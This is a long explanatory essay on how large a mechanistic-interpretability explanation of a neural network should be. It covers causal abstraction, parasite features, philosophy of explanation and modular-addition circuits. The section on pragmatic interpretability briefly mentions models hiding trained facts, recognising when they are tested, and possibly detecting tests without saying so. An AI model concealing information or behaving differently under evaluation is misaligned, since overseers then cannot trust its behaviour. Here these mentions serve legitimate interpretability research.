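Even a simple map can take many more bits to describe than the algorithm. The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers at each position, so specifying one direction in it takes 767 numbers, or about 25,000 bits at 32 bits each. Describing the rule that the model prefers the name that occurs once took about 300 bits.

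A map can supply much of an algorithm's structure, as a small example from Geiger and colleagues shows. Their circuit computes the final answer from the four inputs in one step. It also computes whether the first pair matches, but doesn't use that result. A suitable map still turns it into the XNOR circuit, with both B₁ and B₂. Under this map, setting B₁ to 0 means rewiring the output node so that it reads only the last two inputs. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that this circuit implements the XNOR algorithm, because the map gives complete control over the circuit's behaviour, but they don't think every implementation is a good explanation.

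Causal abstraction alone doesn't rule out two familiar non-explanations, the circuit itself and a single node that goes straight from input to output. Both count as interpretations under the definitions in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. The paper defines interpretive compression as the largest distance between two circuits that fit the same interpretation, and uses it to measure how much the interpretation leaves unspecified. It is zero when a circuit interprets itself through one fixed map, and greatest when the algorithm is a single node and every map is allowed. A useful explanation must lie somewhere in between, but the measure doesn't determine where.

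### Limits on the map

The most common response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The theorem's proof then fails, because a rotation can't assign activations to answers one by one. In the largest Pythia model, rotations came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and their accuracy followed the model's progress on the task. This is what we would expect if the maps detect something the model has learned.

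Networks plausibly also store variables linearly, since later layers can read them easily. Geiger and colleagues describe exceptions in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, which store a symbol in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. They knew of no variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, so linear maps are a reasonable default. But a researcher who assumes linear storage can't use the result as evidence for it. Rotations, which are linear, also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

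A second response is to require successful predictions. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who solves the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child uses the XNOR algorithm and can tell up from down, the child should also be able to solve the task with arrows. A map should likewise make correct predictions about new cases. The flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues trained on indirect object identification did well on new sentences with familiar names, but badly when the names were also new. This strongly suggests that the maps had memorised facts about particular names.

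Prediction is the more convincing test, because a lookup table can't predict results for inputs that aren't in it. Geiger and colleagues also cite experiments in which linear maps helped to predict whether models would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency. But the strength of the test depends on which new inputs are used, since a map could handle new names and still fail on a different sentence structure.

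The remaining option is to count the map's complexity as part of the explanation. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map gave an almost perfect match throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later. A close match therefore requires a less complex map as training proceeds, which could be evidence that the model is acquiring the algorithm.

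This resembles a two-part code with the map's description length added to the total. But nobody has found a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies adding a layer to the map. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never settled the same argument about probes, which are small models trained to read a property from a network's activations.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (2026) that linear maps can also give misleading results. When one direction in the activations separates the inputs by some property and another controls the output, a linear map can join the two even if the network never does. They call the result a parasite feature.

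The mechanism is easiest to see when the variable occupies a single coordinate. An interchange intervention through a linear map then changes the base activations h_base to

h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w,

where r is the direction the map reads and w is the direction it writes. Suppose a model records the gender of a sentence's subject as −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and its grammatical number as −1 for singular. It uses a plural verb when the second value is above 0. "The man" is then (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1). Take a map that reads only gender, r = (1, 0), but writes to both, w = (1, 1). Swapping in "woman" adds (2, 2) to "man", which gives (1, 1), and the model now prefers "are" to "is". Someone looking only at the result would conclude that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

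A rotation must read and write along the same direction. With a direction halfway between gender and number, the same swap adds only (1, 1) and ends at (0, 0), on the boundary. If the gender values were −2 and 2, the swap would cross the boundary. Rotations are therefore safer, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that they can also produce parasite features when the first property separates the inputs widely enough.

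The experiments used maps only slightly richer than rotations. Each map rotates all the activations and then applies a linear transformation to just two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, these maps made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, and rotations had a weaker effect. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations worked about as well as the richer maps. The best rotation and the best richer map each made the intended verb form about 12 times more likely relative to the other form. Restricting the search to rotations may therefore not have prevented the problem.

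No researcher would believe that a competent model chooses verbs by gender, so this case does little harm. A second task, addition, was more realistic. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. A hypothesis from a benchmark was that Llama 3.1 8B has an internal variable for this carry. If so, replacing the variable's value with its value for 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find this variable, but a search using the richer maps found something that passed this test.

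Sutter, Yao and colleagues then used the same method to look for carry features that shouldn't exist, ones that change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. For each number, the method found a map that worked at least 96.6% of the time. Although the original carry feature could control the answer, the model added almost as well without it. Removing the two coordinates behind it lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left accuracy at about 99.1%.

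In a third task, the model read sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and judged whether the sentiment was positive. The maps made its judgement depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment. On average, a swap made the intended judgement 37 times more likely relative to the other, although the adjectives hadn't changed.

One way to tell real features from parasites is to plot the activations. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular subjects already lie where the model produces singular verbs, and plural subjects where it produces plural ones. In the verb and addition tasks, both groups of inputs lie in a region where the output stays the same, and the intervention has to push them out of it. The push is also perpendicular to the direction that separates the groups.

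The test that seemed to find a carry variable in Llama would have given nearly the same result for a rule that adds 7. Llama could still have a carry variable, because the model might store it non-linearly, or other components might have made up for the two missing coordinates.

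## The view that the right size depends on the question

On the fifth view, the right size for an explanation depends on the question, so looking for one circuit that explains "the behaviour" in general is a mistake. For example, the heads that determine which name GPT-2 Small writes help explain why it wrote "Mary" rather than "John", but explaining why it wrote a name at all, rather than "the", requires other parts of the network. Arguments for this view come from philosophers of science, who have long disagreed about how much detail an explanation needs, and from interpretability researchers who judge a finding by its uses.

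### How much detail a mechanism needs

In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of the action potential, the electrical pulse that nerve cells use to send signals. The model includes channels in the cell's membrane, but not the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. The philosopher Carl Craver therefore considered it a "mechanism sketch" rather than a full explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. Critics took Craver to mean that more detail is always better. On that view, the best explanation of anything a neural network does would be the complete list of its weights.

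Craver denies holding that view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* report his reply that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists have good practical reasons to leave things out.

Craver and David Kaplan later restricted the claim to relevant details. They define the complete mechanism for P versus P′ as all and only the factors relevant to why P happened instead of P′ (as set out in Kohar 2018, *From mechanisms to mechanistic explanatory texts*). A factor is relevant if changing it would turn P into P′. Other things being equal, a model that includes more of these factors explains more.

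Kohar's example is a car travelling at 90 km/h. A slight tailwind might explain why it isn't travelling at 88, but not why it isn't standing still. In GPT-2 Small, the average logit difference between the two names is 3.56, and some heads in the 26-head circuit change it by only about 1%. Such a head could likewise help explain why the difference is 3.56 rather than 3.52, but it can't explain by itself why the model prefers "Mary". Almost every component probably affects the exact difference, so a full explanation of it might include most of the network. Craver and Kaplan would have to accept a circuit that large, and leaving parts out to help the reader would make it less complete.

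Changing one factor at a time can also miss factors that matter. The name movers normally copy the right name, but ablating them doesn't turn "Mary" into "John", because the backups take over. The test therefore has to allow changes to several components at once.

Kohar objects that the number of contrasts is unlimited, so Craver and Kaplan's view implies an unlimited number of mechanisms in one car, many of them with the same parts. Kohar would describe one mechanism for each broad phenomenon and use the contrast only to select which parts of the description belong in an answer. This seems sensible for interpretability too, where researchers could keep one large map of a model and take a small circuit from it for each question.

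### Leaving detail out

Other philosophers think omitting detail can make an explanation better, as well as easier to read. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argue in *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms* (2013) that scientists can sometimes explain a system by its pattern of connections, without the specifics of its parts. They illustrate this with network motifs, small wiring patterns that recur in many systems. In one motif, X switches on Y, and Z switches on only when X and Y are both on. If Y responds slowly, a brief burst of X has no effect on Z. This is true whether the parts are genes or neurons, so describing their chemistry would add nothing to the explanation.

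For Levy and Bechtel, then, a circuit that covers most of a network could still have a short explanation if its parts follow a pattern, but not if every part does something different. Boone and Piccinini similarly argue in *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016) that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation doesn't need maximal detail. But Clarke, in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, finds that philosophers who praise abstraction mean four different things by it.

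Michael Strevens offers a procedure for deciding what to omit from an explanation, so that only what made a difference to the event remains. We start with every causal influence on the event, described in the terms of fundamental physics, and deduce from them that the event happens. We then remove each premise that the deduction doesn't need and replace the others with the weakest versions that still work. To explain why a rock broke a window, for example, we replace the rock's exact mass and speed with the fact that it was heavy enough and fast enough.

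Strevens would therefore shorten an explanation of a large circuit in two ways, by dropping parts and by describing the remaining parts more loosely. Gross and colleagues did something similar in their short proofs, which use the fact that a number well below the largest gets very little attention, but not exactly how little. If the circuit still covers most of the network after both steps, every remaining part makes a difference, and Strevens would have to keep them all.

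Strevens also requires an explanation to be cohesive. A rock and a sonic boom can both break a window, but "a rock or a sonic boom" isn't one explanation, because the two processes are too different physically. Likewise, a network that handled each prompt by an unrelated route would need many explanations rather than one very large one. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry questions whether physics provides a principled way to judge cohesion, and deciding when two routes through a network are similar enough to count as one is no easier.

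James Woodward judges explanations by how many "what if things had been different?" questions they answer about the same outcome. Galileo's law, v = gt, gives the speed of a falling object near the Earth's surface. Newton's law of gravitation explains the fall more deeply, because it also covers what would happen if the Earth had a different mass or the object fell from much higher. Adding an unrelated law doesn't help, so Boyle's law and Galileo's law together explain the pressure of a gas no better than Boyle's law alone. For the same reason, adding a bracket-closing head to the circuit for names would not improve the explanation.

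Strevens and Woodward would probably disagree about whether to include the eight backup heads. The naive 13-head circuit gets the right name without them, so we can leave them out when deducing the model's usual answer. But we need them to predict correctly what would happen if the name movers failed.

Woodward's standard seems to favour the whole network, since we could use a complete copy to answer every what-if question about it. Critics have objected more generally that the standard seems to favour low-level explanations. Woodward replies that some details become irrelevant once we know a broader fact. For example, if we know a gas's temperature and pressure, learning how its individual molecules move adds almost nothing to what we know about its large-scale behaviour.

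Researchers can test whether a single variable can stand in for a large circuit. Suppose they think a group of heads passes on only the position of the repeated name. They can swap the heads' outputs between sentences that share this position but differ in other ways. If the model's answers still depend only on the position, the heads' exact outputs don't matter once the position is known. That one variable could then replace a circuit that covers most of the network. If no such variable exists, the large circuit remains the best available explanation.

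### What a person can use

On Daniel Wilkenfeld's account, understanding something means having a compact representation of it from which one can generate whatever information one needs, so it depends partly on the person using the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who draw on this account, add that the compression has to help people understand, which a zip file doesn't obviously do. Someone who wants to predict a network's mistakes may also need a different summary of the same circuit from someone who wants to edit one of its facts. Wilkenfeld's account explains why a short description can fail, but it doesn't provide a way to measure how usable a summary is.

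Zachary Lipton proposed a stricter test in his 2016 paper *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A model is simulatable if a person can use its parameters to work through every step from input to output in a reasonable time. GPT-2 Small needs roughly one multiplication per weight to process one token, which would take a person nearly four years at one multiplication per second. The weights of the 26 heads alone would take about two months, and the 12-node circuit for closing strings would take a few minutes.

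This test sets a vague limit on size, because people differ on how much time is reasonable. It would rule out a circuit that covers most of a language model. But the test doesn't quite measure understanding. People can do long division without knowing why it works, and they can understand why a heated gas expands without tracking individual molecules.

### The recipe instead of the result

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that a network trained on a complex task has any compact explanation. They compare tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable even though there are 255,168 possible games, with Go, where nobody knows a short list of rules for playing well. Any short list for Go would leave out rules that would still improve the player a lot.

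They think recognising objects is more like Go. Much of what people know about the world is arbitrary. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a network that learns them has to store them separately.

Lillicrap and Kording therefore look for the compact account in how the network was made. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies an architecture, an objective (the quantity that training tries to improve) and a learning rule. Students can understand these, and engineers can change them to build new systems. The rest of the information in the trained network comes from the training data.

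The size of the training data is a problem for this proposal. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review of image networks, raises the possibility that an explanation of vision would have to include all of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Lillicrap and Kording accept that the data can't be compressed much, and they don't expect anyone to understand the data as a whole. A language model's training data can be much larger than the network. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of text, while the weights of GPT-2 Small take up about half a gigabyte.

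The recipe also answers a different question, since it can help explain why networks of a certain kind learn to recognise cats. Gross and colleagues could prove more about some of their 151 models that find the largest of four numbers than about others. The recipe can't explain this difference, because it was the same for every model apart from the random starting point.

The argument about arbitrary facts also applies to everything a network can do, but a single behaviour may be much simpler, as the circuit for closing strings shows. By Lillicrap and Kording's high standard, a useful description of a trained network would let engineers write a powerful network by hand. Even that might not be enough to explain a particular network. ARC's hand-built model for finding the second-largest number worked well, but ARC still couldn't fully account for the trained model that had inspired it.

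### A list of virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) judge explanations by several properties that philosophers of science value. They argue that each property makes an explanation more likely to be true. The table gives their verdict on one example, the "straightforward explanation", which records every calculation the network performs on an input.

| Virtue | Meaning | Does the full record have it? |
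|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It fits the data used to develop it | Yes |
| Precision | It makes narrow, risky predictions | Yes |
| Descriptiveness and power | It accounts for each case taken alone | Yes |
| Co-explanation and unification | It accounts for many cases together | No |
| Prior plausibility | It fits what we already know | No |
| Consistency | It doesn't contradict itself | Yes |
| Simplicity | It has few parts, or a short description | No |
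| Fruitfulness | It successfully predicts new data | No |
| Falsifiability | Tests could prove it wrong | Yes |
| Being hard to vary | Small changes make it worse | No |
| Lawfulness | It uses general principles | No |

The record counts as a valid explanation, but not a good one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations, and the record has none of them. Whether it lacks fruitfulness is debatable, because anyone with the weights can produce a record for a new input and so predict the output exactly.

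Simplicity matters even more in this list than it seems to. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit increases

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k(E) is the complexity of E. If both terms are in bits, this is the total length of a two-part code with the sign reversed. Being hard to vary therefore means that no small edit makes the total description shorter, so two of the three leading virtues depend on how we measure simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss three measures, which are the number of entities, the description length and the length of the shortest program, and they regard the choice of measure as an open question.

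Ayonrinde and Jaburi's list of explanatory virtues doesn't include a maximum size. Simplicity can conflict with accuracy, and they allow researchers to weigh the virtues according to what they need an explanation for. This is reasonable if the goal is a useful explanation, but it fits poorly with the claim that the virtues are signs of truth, because a researcher's needs don't affect which explanation is true.

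### Judging a finding by its use

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now works more directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for real goals. For example, getting a model to reveal a fact that researchers trained it to hide could stand in for detecting deception.

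Google DeepMind also recommends trying the simplest methods first and developing more complex ones only when these fail. The simple methods include prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, and steering it, which means adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports this with work at Anthropic on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In that work, simple steering was more effective than complex methods in a Claude Sonnet model.

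By this standard, a finding's value depends on what it lets researchers predict or change, and its size matters only indirectly. One direction in the activations may be enough. A circuit that covers most of the network is worth finding only if it makes something possible that simpler methods don't. The standard is useful because a circuit diagram can look convincing without helping researchers predict or change anything.

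However, people can often change a behaviour without understanding it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a carry feature in Llama that could control the model's sums, although the model could add almost as well without it. This would count as a success on a proxy task that measured only control. Correct predictions about new inputs are better evidence of understanding. For example, Gao and colleagues used their circuit to correctly predict two kinds of bracket mistake.

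The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* calls the new approach "quietly broken". It accepts that pure research on how networks work is slow and uncertain, and hard to defend when time is short, but objects to judging interpretability tools by a chosen downstream metric. Such metrics can improve for the wrong reason. Suppose that steering stops a model from mentioning tests. The model may no longer detect them, or it may detect them without mentioning them, and a count of mentions would be the same in both cases. To tell which has happened, researchers need a claim about what goes on inside the model and an experiment that could disprove it. The pragmatic approach leaves room for this, since Google DeepMind still supports curiosity-driven research if researchers limit their time on it and check the results on a proxy task.

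### Whether the answer is a matter of taste

If the right size depends on the question, researchers could defend almost any circuit by choosing a question to fit it. Elliott Sober makes a similar point in defence of low-level explanations. He writes that "illumination is to some degree in the eye of the beholder" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), whereas the sense in which physics can explain things completely is meant to be objective. In a neural network, the weights would correspond to physics. Sober also argues that extra low-level detail does no real harm, because at worst the explanation explains too much.

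Smoking is a good counterexample. Each cancer-causing chemical in smoke accounts for only some cases of lung cancer, while smoking makes a difference to most. Someone who wants to prevent lung cancer therefore needs to know about smoking more than about any one chemical. Their goal determines which question they ask, but smoking makes a difference to more cases whatever anyone's goals are.

People can choose to ask why a network wrote "Mary" rather than "John", but they can't choose which changes to the network would reverse that preference. If two researchers answer the same question differently, they can run an experiment that shows one of them is wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which two research teams gave apparently valid explanations of how the same model did the same task, but the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent, so the explanations can't both be right even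 if both are useful.

This view works only if the question is much more precise than "How does the model do this task?" The question needs to specify the contrast, the inputs, the granularity, the method of ablation and how closely the circuit must match the model. If any of these is missing, two researchers can find circuits of different sizes without either making a mistake. They should also make these choices before they see the results, so that they can't adjust the question until a favoured circuit meets the criteria.

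A precise question can still have a very large answer. A few attention heads may explain why the model preferred "Mary" in one sentence. But if nearly every component affects the model's choice in some kinds of sentences, then explaining how it gets the right name in every kind it can handle will require nearly the whole network.

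## What each view says when the mechanism is the whole network

A mechanism that takes up nearly the whole network can still have a short explanation. The best-known example is a small transformer that learns modular addition, which means adding numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, 10 + 3 is 1.

### Addition modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. It reads two numbers, a and b, from 0 to 112 and gives a logit to every possible answer c. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible input pairs. It quickly got the training pairs right but did badly on the others, so it had probably memorised its examples. After around 10,000 passes through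 the training data, it got the other pairs right as well. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

The finished network treats numbers as positions on a circle. Pick a whole number k, called a frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The network's first matrix turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point that has moved a steps around the circle, and does the same for b. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two points using the identities

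cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The final matrices then compare the result with every possible answer:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

This equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c. But at a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 to be reliable. The network therefore adds the scores from five of the 56 frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at the others.

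As evidence for this account, Nanda and colleagues found that the embedding matrix had significant weight at only six frequencies, including these five. A sum of the five cosines, with one fitted coefficient each, explained 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits. Most neurons each followed a single frequency, and replacing 433 of the 512 with simple formulas increased the loss by only 3%.

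The ablations are more convincing. The MLP affects the logits almost entirely along 10 directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. The halving matters less than it seems to because the loss was already tiny, but the rise shows that the network can't do the task any other way.

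Two of the four heads help multiply the sines and cosines, the other two strengthen the signal from the inputs, and the MLP's neurons together do the rest of the computation. This explanation therefore doesn't pick out a small part of the network.

### Why one neuron isn't enough

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simpler network, with 512 neurons and no attention, to add modulo 23. Each neuron ended up contributing one frequency. Together the neurons covered all 11 available frequencies, and their strengths were nearly equal, so none dominated.

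The network uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0, but it still gets every answer right if ReLU is swapped for squaring after training. With squaring, a neuron's contribution to the logit for c is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)],

where φ is the neuron's phase, the angle at which its wave starts. Only the first term in the brackets points to the right answer. The other two are noise, and they are larger than the signal. But they depend on φ, so they cancel when a group of neurons has phases spread evenly around the circle. The sum over all the neurons is highest at the right answer, with smaller peaks at 2a and 2b.

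The formula also implies that a much smaller group could work. Three equally strong neurons per frequency, with phases a third of a turn apart, are enough to cancel the noise, so 33 neurons would be enough for 11 frequencies. If the trained network contains neurons with roughly these phases, a search for the smallest part might cut it from 512 neurons to a few dozen without changing its answers. But we would still need the same formula to understand those few dozen, and once we have it, the other neurons need almost no further explanation.

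### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks add in a different way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and called the method described by Nanda and colleagues the Clock. It has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it always weighted both inputs equally, the network averaged the two points on the circle instead. Their midpoint is

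cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line nearest a pair's midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices, hence the name Pizza. The method is weak when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is at the centre, where all the slices meet.

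This weakness made the account testable. The Pizza formula multiplies the Clock's score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so the network should be less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with 75% for the Clock. The network got 32.8% of the answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three, so the circles make up for each other's errors. Small changes to the network's design could switch it between the two methods, and some networks used several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once.

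*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both methods are versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each frequency similarly narrows the possible answers to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the answer is the number that is in all the sets.

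They also prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their bound shows that four random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving the right answer a score that exceeds every other answer's by at least a tenth of its own value. For a modulus of a million, 12 frequencies are enough. So whether these networks run one algorithm or two depends on how much detail we include in the description, and the more general description stays short even for very large tables.

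### The middle layer as an integral

These accounts described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how it computes the outputs from the inputs. Researchers had checked that step only by running the MLP on every input.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, filled this gap for Pizza networks that add modulo 59. They noticed that each neuron has the same main frequency in its input and output weights, that its output phase is twice its input phase, and that the phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons at one frequency is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The exact area is

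∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. (The full Pizza score also includes the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is the same for every neuron at that frequency.)

This account lets us bound the MLP's error without trying any inputs. The curve changes by at most 2 units per unit of φ, so within each rectangle it differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these worst cases gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c. Yip and colleagues then add a small allowance because the output phases aren't exactly double the input phases. The table gives the errors as a share of the integral's average size.

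| Frequency | Actual error, from checking every input | Bound, from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

A bound below 100% shows that the account does better than ignoring the integral altogether. Computing the bound also takes far less work than running the network on every pair of inputs. Running all 3,481 pairs through just one of the MLP's two weight matrices takes about 228 million multiplications, while the work for the bound grows only with the number of neurons plus the number of possible inputs (512 + 59 = 571).

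The bounds are still 11 to 16 times the real errors. The rectangles are packed too densely in some places and too sparsely in others, and the resulting errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues couldn't find a way to prove how much with little computation. The bounds also cover only part of the MLP's calculation. Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2 and bounded only the second half. They made real progress on the hardest layer, but because they left out the first half, the MLP's biases and the paths that bypass the MLP, they haven't yet given a compact proof that the whole network adds correctly.

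The result holds beyond one model. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks and tested each main frequency in the 100 where every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. The actual errors were below 10% in 82% of cases, and for these the median bound on the integral was 47% of the integral's size.

Looking inside the MLP also showed why the network's logits fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula (98% of the variance against 86%), even though its attention was fixed. Most neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which helps most when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza method works poorly.

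### A network with no rule to find

A network that has memorised a table of random answers provides a contrast. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a hackathon project, trained such networks alongside ones that add. The random tables gave the same answer for (a, b) as for (b, a), as addition does, but otherwise followed no rule. The project estimated each network's learning coefficient, which is roughly the number of weights that have to be right for the network to do its task.

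For addition, the estimate grew in proportion to the modulus p. For random tables it grew roughly with p², and up to p = 25 it almost equalled the number of memorised entries, apart from a constant. The estimates for addition were about twice the theoretical value for a single circuit, and those for random tables became less reliable above p = 25. Even so, we would expect this difference in growth if the network trained on addition had learned a rule and the one trained on random tables had memorised a list.

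A single network can also move from a list to a rule during training. Nanda and colleagues found that the five frequencies began gaining influence around the 1,400th pass through the data, thousands of passes before the network did well on new pairs. The memorised answers disappeared only later, under weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Barez and colleagues consider grokking the most complete demonstration so far that researchers who know a mechanism can track how it forms.

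DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured this change with file compression. They simplified each network's weights as far as they could without changing its loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result. On several arithmetic tasks modulo 113, the compressed files grew while the networks memorised, then shrank as the networks learned to handle new inputs. Networks trained without weight decay or similar penalties stayed complex and never learned the rule. Compressing the raw weights showed almost none of this, because they contain mostly random noise.

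Memorising and computing aren't always easy to separate. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained on addition problems, many of them with wrong answers. These networks got only 0.40% of answers right, yet the phases of their neurons still followed the pattern needed for addition, and idealised networks built from those phases got 95.8% right. The weights therefore provided a short account of addition, but it couldn't explain why the trained networks kept giving wrong answers.

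### Five verdicts

Compare the network that adds modulo 113 with one of the same design that has memorised a random table of the same size. Suppose nearly every part of each network helps produce its answers. For the second network this is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since it has thousands of unrelated answers to store.

| View | Does the addition network have an explanation? | Does the memorised table? | Reason |
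|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest part | No | No | Nearly every part takes part in both |
| Shortest description | Yes | No | A formula and five frequencies replace the list of sums, but nothing replaces the random list |
| Shorter proof or less surprise | Yes, though the proof is incomplete | No shorter proof | The integral covers many cases at once, while each random entry needs its own check |
| Map to a simpler algorithm | Yes, with a linear map | Only with an unrestricted map | An unrestricted map can supply structure that the network lacks |
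| Fit to the question | For most questions | For questions about single entries | The rule covers every pair, while an entry covers only one |

The first view can't distinguish the two networks, even if we no longer require the mechanism to be a small part and require only that nothing in it be removable. Both networks would then pass instead of failing.

They differ greatly in description length. Choosing five of 56 frequencies takes about 22 bits, and five coefficients at 8 bits each take another 40. Given the formula, then, about 60 more bits are enough to account for 95% of the variance in 1.4 million logits. The random table has 6,441 independent entries and takes about 44,000 bits. The weights can also be described more briefly. In the network that adds modulo 23, each neuron has 46 weights, which He and colleagues replace with a frequency, a phase and two strengths.

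A proof about the memorised table must cover every entry, because no entry follows from the others. A complete list counts as an explanation under surprise accounting when nothing shorter exists, so on that version of the third view both networks have an explanation, but one explanation is much longer than the other.

Under causal abstraction, the result depends on which maps are allowed. The addition network keeps cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) along fixed directions, so they should be recoverable with a linear map. If any reversible map is allowed, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues applies to both networks. The memorising network would then match an algorithm that first adds a and b and then looks up a correction for each pair, although memorising doesn't require addition. The theorem doesn't apply if only linear maps are allowed, but that restriction doesn't rule out the parasite features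 that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found.

On the fifth view, the trigonometric account explains why the network answers 27 when given 50 and 90, and it does the same for any other pair, but it doesn't explain why the network uses frequency 14 rather than 15. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes the broader point that the ability of Fourier features to represent modular addition doesn't imply that training must find them. He et al. trace the choice of frequency to the starting weights. Several frequencies grow within each neuron, and the one that comes to dominate usually started out strong, with its input and output phases already well aligned.

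For the memorising network, by contrast, we can explain one answer in a line by pointing to the entry the network learned, but explaining all of its answers takes the whole table.

### The part and the account

The two networks show that the size of a part and the size of an account of it are different things. The first is how much of the network has to run to produce the behaviour, and the second is how much we have to be told to work out what that part does. In the addition network, the part is large and the account is short. Conversely, if a large language model stored the random table in one of its MLPs, the part would be a small share of the model, but the account would still take 44,000 bits.

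A defender of small circuits can reply that we should count directions in the MLP's activations instead of neurons. The addition network uses almost all of its neurons but only 10 of the 512 possible directions. This is a good reply, and it is one reason researchers look for features instead of counting neurons. But each of these directions combines many neurons, and Nanda and colleagues identified them by finding the frequencies that the network uses, so the circuit looks small only after we have worked out much of how the network works.

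The defender can also point out that these networks only do addition. A large language model performs thousands of other tasks, so most of its behaviours probably occupy only part of it, as the circuits for choosing names and comparing years seem to. Nanda and colleagues likewise expect larger models to use more circuits, though also larger ones. If so, cases like the addition network will be rare and searching for small parts is a practical way to start, although finding one doesn't tell us whether it contains a rule or a list.

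## How large the circuits found in practice are

Most circuits that researchers have found in language models use a minority of the model's edges, often a few percent for simple, artificial tasks and around a tenth for tasks that depend on meaning. Circuits that take up a whole model are rare, and the clearest examples depend on how the researcher selected the circuit.

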